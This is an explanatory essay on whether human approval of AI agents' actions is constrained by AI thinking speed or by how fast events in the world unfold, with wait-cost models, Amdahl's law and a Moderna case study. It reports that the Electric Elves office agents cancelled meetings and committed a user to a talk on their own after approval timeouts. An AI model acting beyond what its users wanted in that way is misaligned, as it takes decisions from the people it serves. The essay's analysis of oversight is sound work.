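# Human approval of AI decisions: does the AI's thinking speed or the pace of the world set the time limit?

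## Why might a fast AI leave no time for human approval?

Human approval of AI decisions means that an AI system proposes an action and a person can refuse it before it takes effect. It matters most for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out long sequences of steps on their own, such as editing files, sending messages or moving money. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how developers design such agents to ask their users for permission as they work. The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight one of its main protections against risk.

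Computers work much faster than people do. An AI agent may settle on its next step in a second or two, while the person responsible for it is in a meeting or asleep. Some conclude that people will have to give up approving what AI does because there will be no time for it. Others answer that the AI's speed doesn't matter, and that the time available depends on how soon something in the world will change, such as a car hitting a wall, a price moving or a missile landing.

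### Approval, monitoring and review

Suppose an AI agent pays a company's invoices. Under approval, the agent prepares each payment but sends it only after an employee agrees. Under monitoring, the agent sends payments as it makes them, while an employee watches and can stop it. Under review, an accountant checks last week's payments and tries to recover the wrong ones. The phrase "human in the loop" doesn't distinguish between these arrangements. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to several traditions, including aviation, where the human is there to prevent unintended harm, the debate on autonomous weapons, where the human is there to authorise consequential actions, and machine learning, where the human is there to supply feedback for training.

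Approval and monitoring differ most when the person does nothing. If an employee who must approve each payment falls ill, no payments go out, but if the employee only monitors them, they all still go out. A fast machine can therefore act before a monitor can intervene, but it cannot act before an approver decides, as long as the hold on its actions works. Its speed can only increase what is lost by waiting for approval.

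Much current writing on AI speed is about monitoring. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes oversight as watching agents in real time and overriding them where necessary, and finds this difficult to ensure when agents operate at superhuman speed and scale. Emergency switches and rollbacks (restoring an earlier state) may also fail once an agent has done something irreversible. That is a reason to want approval before an agent acts, provided the approval is real. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that approval becomes "largely formal" unless the reviewer has useful evidence, enough time to weigh it, the power to intervene and a way to change the result. The dispute here is about the reviewer's time.

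### The argument from the AI's speed

The argument is much older than the AI agents it now applies to. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, made it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). At the time, the most impressive learning machines played draughts. Wiener was answering people who assumed that humans could always intervene in a machine they had made.

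He granted that people might come to understand any machine sooner or later, but "later" could mean long after the machine had finished its task, so that human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". To control a machine effectively, people's understanding must keep pace with it, and they may lose that control if they act too slowly. His example was a driver whose car may hit a wall before the driver can see it, react and brake.

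Wiener argued that human control depends on feedback as well as quick reactions, because a person needs to know what the machine is doing before correcting it. He compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient whose muscles may be healthy cannot stand because he gets no signal about the position of his limbs. Similarly, people overseeing a machine that processes data faster than they can may have a working off switch but not know when to use it until too late. Wiener concluded that if a machine's action is so fast and irrevocable that people lack the data to intervene before it is complete, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

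His argument was about a machine already running. It becomes an argument against human approval only if making the machine wait for a person's answer would sacrifice too much. A later thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes that premise look plausible. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) described "speed superintelligence", which *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of notes on the book, defines as a system that can do everything a human intellect can, "but much faster". The simplest case would be a detailed computer copy of a human brain on fast hardware. Bostrom imagined such a copy running at ten thousand times human speed, in a passage quoted in full in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024). It would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, it would watch the cup sink towards the carpet over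 several hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of papers and take a nap.

If this mind asks a person for permission, and the person takes one minute to read the request and answer it, the mind waits the equivalent of a week of its own time. At a million times human speed, the other figure Bostrom used, the wait is nearly two years.

How much this matters depends on how often the AI has to ask for approval. *Superintelligence 15*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, argues that an AI loses little if it checks in with a person once a day and does an enormous number of tasks in between, but could become very slow if it must wait for a person to understand fully every choice about its internal resources. Even a disadvantage that is minor compared with the catastrophe it guards against may be too large for supervised AIs to compete with more autonomous ones. *Law at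 the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a related legal problem in which the speed and volume of agents' actions exceed the span of control of the person legally responsible for them. This already strains accountability where one person oversees one agent.

The argument is that an AI can decide and act in far less time than a person needs to notice a request, understand it and reply, so waiting for approval before each action wastes most of its speed. The faster the AI, the more speed it loses, so on this argument whoever deploys it will eventually drop approval or keep it only as a formality.

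### The argument from the pace of the world

The argument is weak where it calls the subjective week spent waiting "lost". The AI's owner loses something only if acting earlier would have achieved more, which doesn't follow from the AI's thinking speed alone.

Wiener's car does not think, and the driver's time to react is limited by the car's speed and its distance from the wall. If the wall is forty metres ahead and the car is travelling at twenty metres a second, the driver has two seconds, less the time needed for braking. A computer that thinks a million times faster than the driver would use those two seconds far better, but it would have no more time. Bostrom's teacup also reaches the carpet at the same moment whoever is watching. *Superintelligence 5*, an earlier post from the same reading group, summarises Bostrom's remark that the outside world would seem very slow to a mind that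 fast, which might cope partly by being very small or virtual. Either would give it surroundings that respond faster.

In another of Wiener's examples, the machinery runs at ordinary factory speed. A bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner may go bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He had six months to act but lacked the information. Wiener's general point was that trouble arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever is faster.

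*There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) gives the fullest account of such mismatches. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, began from the observation that if everything sped up equally, nothing would change. Something has sped up when more events of one kind happen relative to events of another kind, or when one event now comes before another that it used to follow. Control depends on this order. A thermostat works as long as it can keep up with the temperature, even if both become faster. If only the temperature starts changing faster, the thermostat may fall behind, and a regulator that has fallen behind can be worse than having no regulator.

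Sandberg applied the same reasoning to organisations. An empire cannot hold a province if rebels have time to entrench before the army arrives from the capital, which is a reason to give local governors the power to respond. In general, an organisation's leaders are unlikely to cope with a challenge that develops faster than they can notice it, understand it and react. Sandberg called the difference in speed between computation and the people or systems controlling it a "cybernetic gap", and the difference between computation and the human world an "ethical gap". The ethical gap makes it hard to set the goals that fast systems pursue.

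This supports the second thesis, since the size of the gap depends on events as well as thinking. But Sandberg also worried about fast computers, for a reason that could support the first thesis. Many systems contain feedback loops in which a disturbance amplifies itself, and friction and delay keep the growth slow enough to control. Faster computation and communication reduce the friction, so events move faster and the people in charge have less time to intervene, even though they are no slower than before.

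MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a similar case on the scale of history. They imagine the inventions and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 packed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Human thought and institutions do not speed up so easily. If they sped up by the same factor, history would follow the same course, only faster. Instead, decision-makers would be like people living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In this scenario, AI shortens the time for decisions by speeding up technological change.

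*slow motion videos as ai risk intuition pumps*, a post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, recommends showing people a slowed-down film and asking them to imagine AI deciding and acting ten million times faster than humans, who would be nearly stationary, like plants. In the comments, one reader asked whether AI could act that much faster, since motors and other moving parts are hard to control below a certain time scale. Another gave the example of a military drone that needs a person's confirmation before it fires. Removing the person would remove one delay, the reader argued, but making the drone move a hundred times faster would take at least ten thousand times the energy. The reply was that an AI that could avoid waiting for people would still have an advantage over one that couldn't, and that thinking a hundred times faster than an enemy is like fighting one who gets only four days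 a year. Both points can be true, and which matters more depends on the decision.

### Four lengths of time

Decisions are easier to compare if we distinguish four quantities. *Thinking time* is how long the AI takes to reach a decision. *Approval time* is how long people take to notice a request, understand it, decide and send the answer. The *response time of the environment* is how long the world takes to change, or to return the result of an action or experiment. The *decision window* is how long a decision can wait before the harm from delay outweighs the benefit of approval.

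Whether human approval has a time limit depends first on the kind of environment. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. In a *synchronous environment*, nothing changes until the agent acts, however long it reasons. A *real-time environment* updates at a fixed interval, applying the agent's action if one is ready and moving to its next state without one if not. The difference is one of degree, since a real-time environment with a long enough interval is effectively synchronous. The paper describes coding and most computer use as naturally static in this sense. The draughts board that Wiener's learning machines played on was static too. The definitions concern an agent that is still thinking, but they apply equally well to one that is waiting for permission.

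In the table below, the times for the airbag, the car and the missiles come from Sandberg.

| Decision | What sets the window | Time available | Room for a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing an airbag | A crash already under way | 15 to 30 milliseconds | None |
| Steering a car | The road and other traffic | Seconds to tens of seconds | The driver's own decision, rarely a second person's |
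| Answering a missile launch | The missile's flight | About 30 minutes between Moscow and Washington, 5 between Islamabad and Delhi | A telephone call in the first case, very little in the second |
| Saving an agent's edit to a program | Whoever needs the edit | Often hours or days | Ample |

The table does not include the computer's thinking time. Dedicated electronics could already make the airbag decision in time in the early 1970s. The faster processors that followed mostly made the decision more sophisticated and did not change how much time a crash allows.

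On the first thesis, the AI's speed sets the limit, and approval drops out as thinking time shrinks relative to approval time. On the second, the limit is the decision window, which depends on how quickly the environment responds. If an AI became a thousand times faster and everything else stayed the same, the first thesis implies that people would have less room to approve, while the second implies that the window would be unchanged and people might even get more of it. For example, with five minutes' warning of a missile, a system that needs four minutes for its analysis leaves one for the person, while a system that needs a second leaves almost all five. Defenders of the first thesis can reply that everything else will not stay the same. Fast AIs may speed up the events around them, and they may ask people so many questions at once that nobody could answer them all, even if each one could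 wait.

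## What determines how long a decision can wait?

In the early 2000s, researchers at the University of Southern California built a mathematical model of how long a machine should wait for a person's decision, after software assistants in their office had judged this badly.

### The Electric Elves

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the Electric Elves, a team of software agents that did office chores for about ten members of a research group from June to December 2000. Each person had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch, volunteer its user as a speaker and track the user's location by GPS. Its hardest task was deciding whether its user would get to a meeting on time. Friday could ask the user, who generally knew better, but the user might not answer, and meanwhile the other attendees were waiting in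 the meeting room.

In the first version, Friday learned from its user's past choices which decisions to make itself and which to hand over. After handing over a decision, it waited indefinitely, and people turned up for meetings and waited for an answer that never came. The researchers then added a five-minute time limit for the user's reply, after which Friday decided alone.

This helped, but when the agents began running around the clock they made serious mistakes. One wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its time limit had expired and it had to choose. Milind Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give, also after a time limit expired. It had already cancelled his meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples. Another agent postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each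 time. It had learned its rule correctly, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else.

As the two time-limit failures show, the fixed five-minute limit did not depend on how urgent the decision was, and when it expired, the decision went to an agent that was not fit to make it. *Electric Elves* (2008), the team's later retrospective, says that the project was about coordination among agents and that the question of how much an agent should decide for itself came up unexpectedly.

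### The transfer-of-control model

Scerri and colleagues modeled a single decision that either an agent or a person could make. Each has a *decision quality*, the expected value of the decision they would make, given how likely they are to be wrong and how harmful a mistake would be. The model also includes the probability that the person has answered by time t. For the Electric Elves, approval took an average of five minutes for a user at a workstation, an hour for one carrying a palmtop computer, and two days if the question was whether to give a talk.

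The *wait cost*, W(t), is the loss caused by leaving the decision unmade until time t. It normally rises until a deadline, after which waiting longer does no further harm. The agent can also postpone the matter, for example by moving a meeting back 15 minutes. At any time after that, the wait cost is what it would have been 15 minutes earlier, but the change disrupts everyone's plans.

A decision made at time t is worth its quality minus W(t), the value lost by waiting until then. The expected value of asking a person is the average of this figure over all possible response times, weighted by their probability. An agent that acts at once gets its own decision quality and loses nothing to waiting. If it asks and waits, it gets the person's decision quality but loses value with every delay, including the occasional very long one. A time limit caps that loss, but the agent must fall back on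 its own judgement when no answer comes. Postponement gives the person longer to reply.

The table shows the values the researchers calculated for some of these choices. The user participated actively in the small meeting and passively in the large one.

| Meeting and user's location | Act at once | Ask and wait | Ask, then act | Ask, postpone, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
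| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large, in the office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | −200,000 trillion | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The huge negative numbers come from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so their size can't be taken literally, but the ranking is more believable. Asking with a time limit is far better than acting at once in three of the four cases. In the last, where a roomful of people is waiting for someone who is hard to reach, asking adds nothing. Postponing barely changes the result for a user in the office, who will probably answer soon anyway, and it makes things worse for one who is away and may not answer even with the extra time.

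Scerri and colleagues also simulated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers and found that the best policy depended on how fast the wait cost grew. When it grew very slowly, it was usually best to give the decision to whoever would make it best and leave it there. When it grew fast, the agent did best to give that person a brief chance to decide and then act itself. In between, the best plan often involved several handovers and postponements. In the meeting software, the agent asked its user most often when colleagues' time had a moderate value. When their time had a low value, a mistake by the agent did little harm, and when it had a very high value, the agent could not risk waiting for a user who might not reply.

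The researchers rebuilt the Electric Elves on this model and effectively barred the agents from postponing a meeting more than three times. Over seven months the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half were postponed or cancelled, often by the agent acting on its own, and none of the earlier disasters recurred. Some users started arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late. The new version also weighed the harm from mistakes more carefully, so its success was not due to better timing alone. Its users were a small research group that included its designers.

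### A worked example

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. It simplifies one that Scerri and colleagues worked through in an appendix.

Let the loss from waiting t minutes be W(t) = c(e^(wt) − 1). It starts at zero and rises faster and faster, with c setting its scale and w setting how quickly it grows. The person answers at random, at a constant rate of p per minute, so approval takes 1/p minutes on average, and the chance of an answer in the next minute doesn't depend on how long the agent has already waited. The deadline is far off. The gain from human judgement, g, is the person's decision quality minus the agent's.

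The probability density of an answer at time t is pe^(−pt). Multiplying this by W(t) and integrating over all t gives the expected wait cost:

c × (p/(p − w) − 1) = cw/(p − w), provided that w is less than p.

If w is at least p, the expected cost is infinite, because the cost of a late answer grows at least as fast as late answers become rarer. Otherwise, asking is better than acting at once if g > cw/(p − w), or equivalently, if w < gp/(g + c).

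Suppose the person takes ten minutes to answer on average, so p = 0.1 per minute, and c = 1 and g = 5. Asking is then worthwhile as long as w is below 0.5/6, or about 0.083 per minute.

At that rate, a ten-minute delay causes a loss of 1.3, far less than the gain of 5. But the expected loss from waiting is also 5, because about one answer in twenty takes more than half an hour, and those answers account for over 70% of it. An agent that could stop waiting after a while would avoid most of the expected loss.

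If the person has not answered by time t, the agent should keep waiting as long as the expected gain from waiting a moment longer is greater than the added loss. An answer arrives at rate p and is worth g, so the expected gain grows at rate pg, while the loss from waiting grows at rate W′(t). The decision window closes when these two rates are equal, which in this example happens after ln(gp/cw)/w minutes.

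| w, per minute | Net gain from asking and waiting indefinitely | When the window closes | Net gain from asking until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.89 | 6.5 hours | 4.89 |
| 0.05 | 4.00 | 46 minutes | 4.05 |
| 0.083 | 0 | 21.5 minutes | 2.91 |
| 0.1 | Unlimited loss | 16 minutes | 2.39 |
| 0.2 | Unlimited loss | 4.6 minutes | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | Unlimited loss | At once | 0 |

With a well-chosen time limit, asking is worthwhile until w reaches 0.5, six times the rate at which open-ended waiting stops being worthwhile. But the limit has to match the decision. The Electric Elves' five minutes would be about right in the fifth row and much too short in the first.

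How the wait cost grows matters as much as its size. If it rises at a steady rate, pg either always exceeds that rate or never does, so the agent should either wait indefinitely or not ask at all. Scerri and colleagues likewise found that an agent that has handed over a decision has no reason to take it back if wait costs do not accelerate and the person's chance of answering stays constant. The wait cost may also stay at zero until a deadline and then jump to its maximum, as when someone must stop a chemical reaction within 35 seconds. The decision can then wait only 35 seconds, and a person who takes ten minutes to answer on average has about a 6% chance of answering in time.

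### Where the AI's speed comes in

The condition for asking contains c, w, p and g, but not the AI's thinking time. This is partly because Scerri and colleagues assumed that the agent could decide instantly, or fast enough for the delay not to matter.

Without that assumption, a slow AI uses up part of the window, as with the missile warning earlier. It also raises the expected cost of then waiting for a person. If w is 0.05 and the AI must think for five minutes before it can act or ask its question, that cost rises from 1 to 1.28, because each minute of delay does more harm by the time the wait begins.

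Thinking time matters when it is about as long as the window. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) studied this for automated laboratories, where an experiment carries on while a language model reasons about it. Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, had to accept or reject simulated samples, and the system rejected any sample whose answer came late. In a separate test without a time limit, letting the model reason before answering had cut its losses from bad decisions by 79%. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, much of that benefit disappeared. The answers that missed the deadline were worth about five times as much as those that met it. In the main test, reasoning first delivered less than half the value of answering directly, although a smaller repeat did not reproduce that ranking. A faster model would have done better here, but it would not have displaced any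 human approver, since nobody can review a sample in two seconds.

For the AI's speed to count against human approval, then, it must change something else in the formula.

A faster AI might lose more by waiting. Sandberg pointed out that as computers get faster, more can happen in any given interval, so more is lost when that interval is wasted. An AI that works a thousand times faster than another loses a thousand times as much work in ten idle minutes, but it is idle only if it has nothing else to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can either search for missing information or ask a person. It finds that having other work can make it best for an agent to ask sooner, because the answer can arrive while the agent is busy. In one example, an agent buying supplies does not know how long a delivery may take. If it still has costs to calculate, it should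 ask the manager immediately and do the calculations in the meantime. If it has nothing left to do, it should look through old orders first. With one set of numbers, one extra unit of work raised the probability that the person would answer a question from 50% to 75%.

Today the expensive delays are usually the ones that keep people waiting. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) estimated the cost of using AI agents, including the time users spend waiting. That time made up roughly 58% to 98% of the total. In one set of programming tasks, the model GPT-5.6-sol cost $1.24 per task in usage charges and $4.62 once the user's time was included. The share would be lower for users who do something else while the agent works. An agent that pauses for approval uses almost no computing, so the pause mostly matters because it delays whoever needs the result, and that delay doesn't depend on how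 fast the agent can think.

The AI's speed could also raise w by making events move faster, as when other machines react to its actions. In the example, if w rises from 0.05 to 0.2, the window shrinks from 46 minutes to less than five, which is usually too short for someone who takes ten minutes on average to answer.

Finally, a fast AI may send so many requests that people take longer to answer each one, which lowers p. Scerri and colleagues noted that giving a user many decisions reduces the chance of a prompt answer to any of them, but their model treats each decision in isolation. The effect is easy to add because the break-even value of w is proportional to p. If more requests lengthen the average approval time from 10 minutes to 100, asking and waiting stops being worthwhile at a w of 0.0083 instead of 0.083, even though no decision has become more urgent. Wang and colleagues quantify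 this delay for pairs of agents that share one person. If both agents have stopped work and the person is available half the time, answering one first makes the other wait two extra periods on average.

### Actions that cannot be undone

People have more reason to wait before an action that they cannot reverse. In the worked example, reversibility changes g. Suppose an agent wants to delete some records, one in a hundred such deletions would be a mistake, and a person would catch half of those mistakes. If a mistaken deletion is permanent and the loss is 1,000, asking is worth 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 5. If a backup exists and restoring it reduces the loss to 10, asking is worth 0.05, and open-ended waiting stops being worthwhile when w reaches about 0.005 instead of 0.083.

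Economists give another reason to delay, which applies even if nobody will correct the decision-maker. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observed that a firm usually cannot get its money back after investing but can often invest later, when it knows more about prices and costs. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) showed that the simple rule of investing whenever benefits exceed costs leaves out the option to wait, and that with reasonable numbers a firm may do best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs. The OECD calls the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment "quasi-option value". It exists only if the outcome is uncertain and there is a chance to learn more.

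That last condition matters for approval because waiting may produce useful information if a person is examining the request, but often produces none while it sits unread. Sometimes the information comes from events instead. As a meeting approached, users of the Electric Elves could predict more accurately whether they would be on time, so an agent sometimes did better to wait before asking them.

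Delay can also do permanent harm. Sandberg noted that choosing fast can close off later choices, but that staying in a risky situation can be worse than taking a risk to get out of it. For example, if a security agent waits for approval to disconnect a computer while an intruder is copying its files, nobody can retrieve the files copied during the wait. Disconnecting the computer is easy to undo, because someone can reconnect it in a minute. In this case the agent should act first and let a person reverse the action, an arrangement that Scerri and colleagues suggested as an extension of their model.

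*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual advice to designers, which is that irreversible actions, such as sending emails and making purchases, should always require approval and reversible ones generally should not. This is a little too simple, because firing an airbag is also irreversible and waiting for approval would defeat its purpose. When there is enough time for approval, the rule identifies the decisions where human judgement is worth most, and there may be few of them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents using the company's models and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, while 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. Anthropic's own model classified the actions one at a time, so it could have missed harm that builds up over many reversible steps. Nearly half of the actions were in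 software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo, so the share of irreversible actions could be higher in medicine or finance.

### Does a hurried answer count?

So far g has been fixed, meaning that the person's judgement is equally good however quickly they answer. Scerri and colleagues' general model allows decision quality to change as people learn more or have longer to think. For the Electric Elves, however, they assumed that any answer a user gave was correct, and Wang and colleagues assume the same about people answering today's AI agents. This assumption is reasonable when someone is asked whether they will make it to a three o'clock meeting, but much less reasonable when they have to approve a long program they haven't read.

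Suppose a careful review takes ten minutes on average and gains 5, while a quick glance takes one minute and gains 1. When w is 0.05, the careful review is worth 4 after subtracting the wait cost and the glance is worth 0.95, so pressing the reviewer to answer ten times faster would lose about three-quarters of the benefit. The glance becomes the better choice only when w exceeds about 0.08, and by then neither is worth much.

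Sandberg described this pressure on drone pilots. As the rest of the system speeds up, the pilot becomes its slowest part and the biggest limit on its performance. But acting responsibly takes time, and the pilot will get the blame for both poor performance and morally questionable actions.

Time limits may also cut off the most valuable answers. In the laboratory study, the model tended to take longest over the decisions where reasoning helped most. Barazandeh and colleagues give an example in which answers are worth 0.2 on average and half of them arrive in time. Multiplying these figures gives an estimated benefit of 0.1 per decision. But if the answers that arrive in time are worth only 0.05 each and the late ones 0.35, the real benefit is 0.025, a quarter of the estimate. They measured language models, and human reviewers may behave differently. If people also take longest over the requests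 that most need their judgement, an organisation that measures how good its reviewers are separately from how often they answer in time will overestimate how much their approval protects it.

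## Where must a fast thinker wait for the world?

Researchers have to follow cancer patients for five years to find out whether a new drug keeps them alive that long. Waiting two weeks for an ethics committee's approval adds less than 1% to that time. An AI running the trial would wait just as long for the result, however fast it could think.

### Steps that thinking cannot speed up

Distance causes some of these waits. A radio signal takes at least three minutes to reach Mars, so an AI on Earth that sends a command to a rover there cannot see the result for at least six minutes. Other waits come from processes that run at their own pace. Bacteria need time to multiply, engineers usually test concrete's strength 28 days after pouring it, and a large factory can take years to build.

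Thinking can replace an experiment only when the answer follows from what the thinker already knows, as it often does in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says AI has progressed rapidly in fields like mathematics and physics, where people can often evaluate an idea without testing it in the physical world. It contrasts these fields with biology, where progress depends on laboratory experiments that take time and money.

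Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and has worked in biology and neuroscience, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that such limits would hold even for a very large number of very capable AIs. He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing laboratory equipment.

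Amodei thought it wrong to expect this population either to transform the world within days or to add very little. He borrowed an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, and extra intelligence likewise helps less once something else is scarce. The first such limit on his list was the speed of the outside world, including the time it takes to communicate with people and to run existing software. Another was a lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, so a superintelligent physicist might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. He also listed systems too chaotic to predict, the laws of physics, and human constraints such as the legal requirements for clinical trials.

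Only some of these limits give people more time to approve an AI's decisions. A slow experiment does, because the AI can't take the next step until the result arrives, but a chaotic system such as the weather keeps changing whether or not anyone can predict it, so it gives them no extra time. Legal requirements slow an AI down only if it respects them or people can force it to comply. Amodei assumed an AI that would not want to break laws or harm people, and noted that without this assumption the discussion returns to the risks of AI.

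### Amodei's estimate for biology

Experiments on cells can take days or weeks, experiments on animals take months, and studies of people often take years. Amodei nevertheless guessed that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He reasoned that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of progress in biology, and that better researchers would make them sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

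He was "very skeptical" that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, but open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten, even though the second rate is at least as high as the first. He explained that experiments involve a fixed delay, and that researchers must repeat them a certain number of times to learn what they cannot work out by logic. Beyond that delay, a lot of work can go on in parallel.

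Suppose that developing a treatment takes six experiments of four months each, and that each depends on the results of the one before. The treatment will take two years whether one AI works on it or a million do. But a million AIs with enough laboratories could develop a thousand treatments in parallel, all finishing after two years. If human approval took a week per experiment, each treatment would take six weeks longer, or about 6%, though people would have to handle 6,000 requests instead of the six for a single treatment.

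Some readers thought Amodei had underestimated what stronger AI could do. In a discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that he seemed to assume AI would stay only a little smarter than the best humans for five to ten years, without arguing that progress would stop there. Another replied that AIs would put many times more intellectual work into a problem than civilisation has ever spent on any topic, so it is hard to be confident that they would find no way to speed up or avoid the bottlenecks. A third thought that human-like robots alone could make experiments at least ten times faster.

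Amodei partly anticipated this in a footnote. He expected AI to help build stronger AI, but thought the effect would be smaller than people imagine because factors other than intelligence would become the limit. That reply works only as long as those factors stay fixed, and he expected intelligence to find ways around many of them over time, for instance by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells. The disagreement is therefore largely about how soon experiments will get faster. This matters for human approval because faster experiments affect it quite differently from faster thinking.

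### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a computation helps only in proportion to the time that part used to take. If the part takes a fraction p of the original time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. However large s becomes, the overall gain can never exceed 1/(1 − p).

The same formula applies to a research project. In an invented example, an AI spends 10 days thinking, the experiments take 30 days and people take 2 days to approve the work, for a total of 42 days. Thinking takes up 10/42 of the time, so even infinitely fast thinking would leave 32 days and make the project only about 1.3 times faster (42/32). The table shows the effect of making the thinking 1,000 times faster and then speeding up the experiments too.

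| | Thinking, days | Experiments, days | Approval, days | Total, days | Approval's share | Speed-up from dropping approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original project | 10 | 30 | 2 | 42 | 5% | 1.05 times |
| Thinking 1,000 times faster | 0.01 | 30 | 2 | 32 | 6% | 1.07 times |
| Experiments also 10 times faster | 0.01 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 40% | 1.7 times |
| Experiments also 100 times faster | 0.01 | 0.3 | 2 | 2.3 | 87% | 7.5 times |

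Making the AI think a thousand times faster barely changes the share of the project's time spent waiting for approval. Making the experiments ten times faster raises that share from 2 days out of 32 to 2 days out of 5, even though people take no longer to answer. A company has little reason to risk dropping approval when experiments are slow, but it has a much stronger reason once they speed up.

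The argument from the AI's speed is stronger when the project involves no experiments. If the AI thinks for 10 days and people then take 2 days to approve the result, thinking a thousand times faster cuts the total from 12 days to just over 2, nearly all of it approval. The project could be a mathematical proof, or a program that the AI can test in seconds. Even then, the delay matters only if someone needs the result sooner, and a finished proof can usually wait two days without harm.

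Amdahl's law also assumes that the steps happen one after another. If people can study the plan for the next experiment while the current one is running, some or all of their two days overlap with time the AI would have spent waiting anyway. They can't do this when the decision depends on a result that has just come in.

### The Moderna vaccine

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows how long the stages of an exceptionally urgent project took. The Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Moderna (2020) told its shareholders that the company and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) settled on the vaccine's design two days later. Moderna completed the first batch for use in people on 7 February. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, 63 days after the design was final, according to the company's announcement, reposted as Pipeline Review's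 *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing*.

The later dates come from the *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2020) by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. The FDA received Moderna's request for emergency authorisation on 30 November and completed its review on 18 December.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | Share of total |
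|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11 to 13 January | 2 | 0.6% |
| Making and checking the first batch, preparing the first trial | 13 January to 16 March | 63 | 18% |
| Trials in people | 16 March to 30 November | 259 | 76% |
| The FDA's final review | 30 November to 18 December | 18 | 5% |

If an AI had designed the vaccine in one second and nothing else had changed, the FDA would have finished its review on 16 December instead of 18 December.

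The two days leave out a lot of earlier thinking. Moderna had spent the previous two years working with the NIH, and the new virus resembled the one that causes MERS, another respiratory disease. Moderna had also tested mRNA vaccines on more than 2,000 volunteers in nine clinical trials since 2015. A faster thinker might have shortened this preparation, but much of it was experiments too.

The main trial would have taken months however fast anyone could think. Its roughly 30,400 participants were to receive two injections a month apart. The main analysis counted only cases of COVID-19 that began at least 14 days after the second injection, so nobody could contribute to that result until about six weeks after their first. The researchers then had to wait for enough people to catch the disease. By 7 November they had counted 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group. Two weeks later they had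 196. The vaccine's estimated efficacy hardly changed, from 94.5% to 94.1%, but the estimate became more certain, with the lower end of the confidence interval rising from 86.5% to 89.3%.

A larger trial would have produced cases sooner, but it couldn't have shortened the month between injections or the two months a side effect can take to appear. Amodei drew the same distinction between running experiments in parallel and waiting for each one to finish.

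The trial continued during the FDA's 18-day review, so the review did not simply add 18 days to the wait for evidence. When Moderna applied, its safety data covered a median of seven weeks after the second injection. On 7 December it sent the FDA further data with a median of nine weeks. The reviewers confirmed that these did not change their conclusions about safety, and an outside advisory committee discussed the vaccine on 17 December. Regulators also spent time on the vaccine outside those 18 days. Flagship Pioneering's *Moderna timeline* records that the FDA cleared the company to begin the second phase of trials on 12 May, six days before Moderna announced interim results from the first. The table counts such decisions as part of the trials.

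Amodei wrote that the mRNA vaccines took nine months to approve and arguably should have taken about two. With Moderna's schedule of injections, two months would have left less than three weeks to count cases among even the earliest volunteers, so regulators would have had to accept a different trial or weaker evidence. The line between experiment and approval is therefore less clear than it looks in the table. Biology limited how soon the evidence could arrive, but a good part of the 259 days depended on how much evidence people decided they needed.

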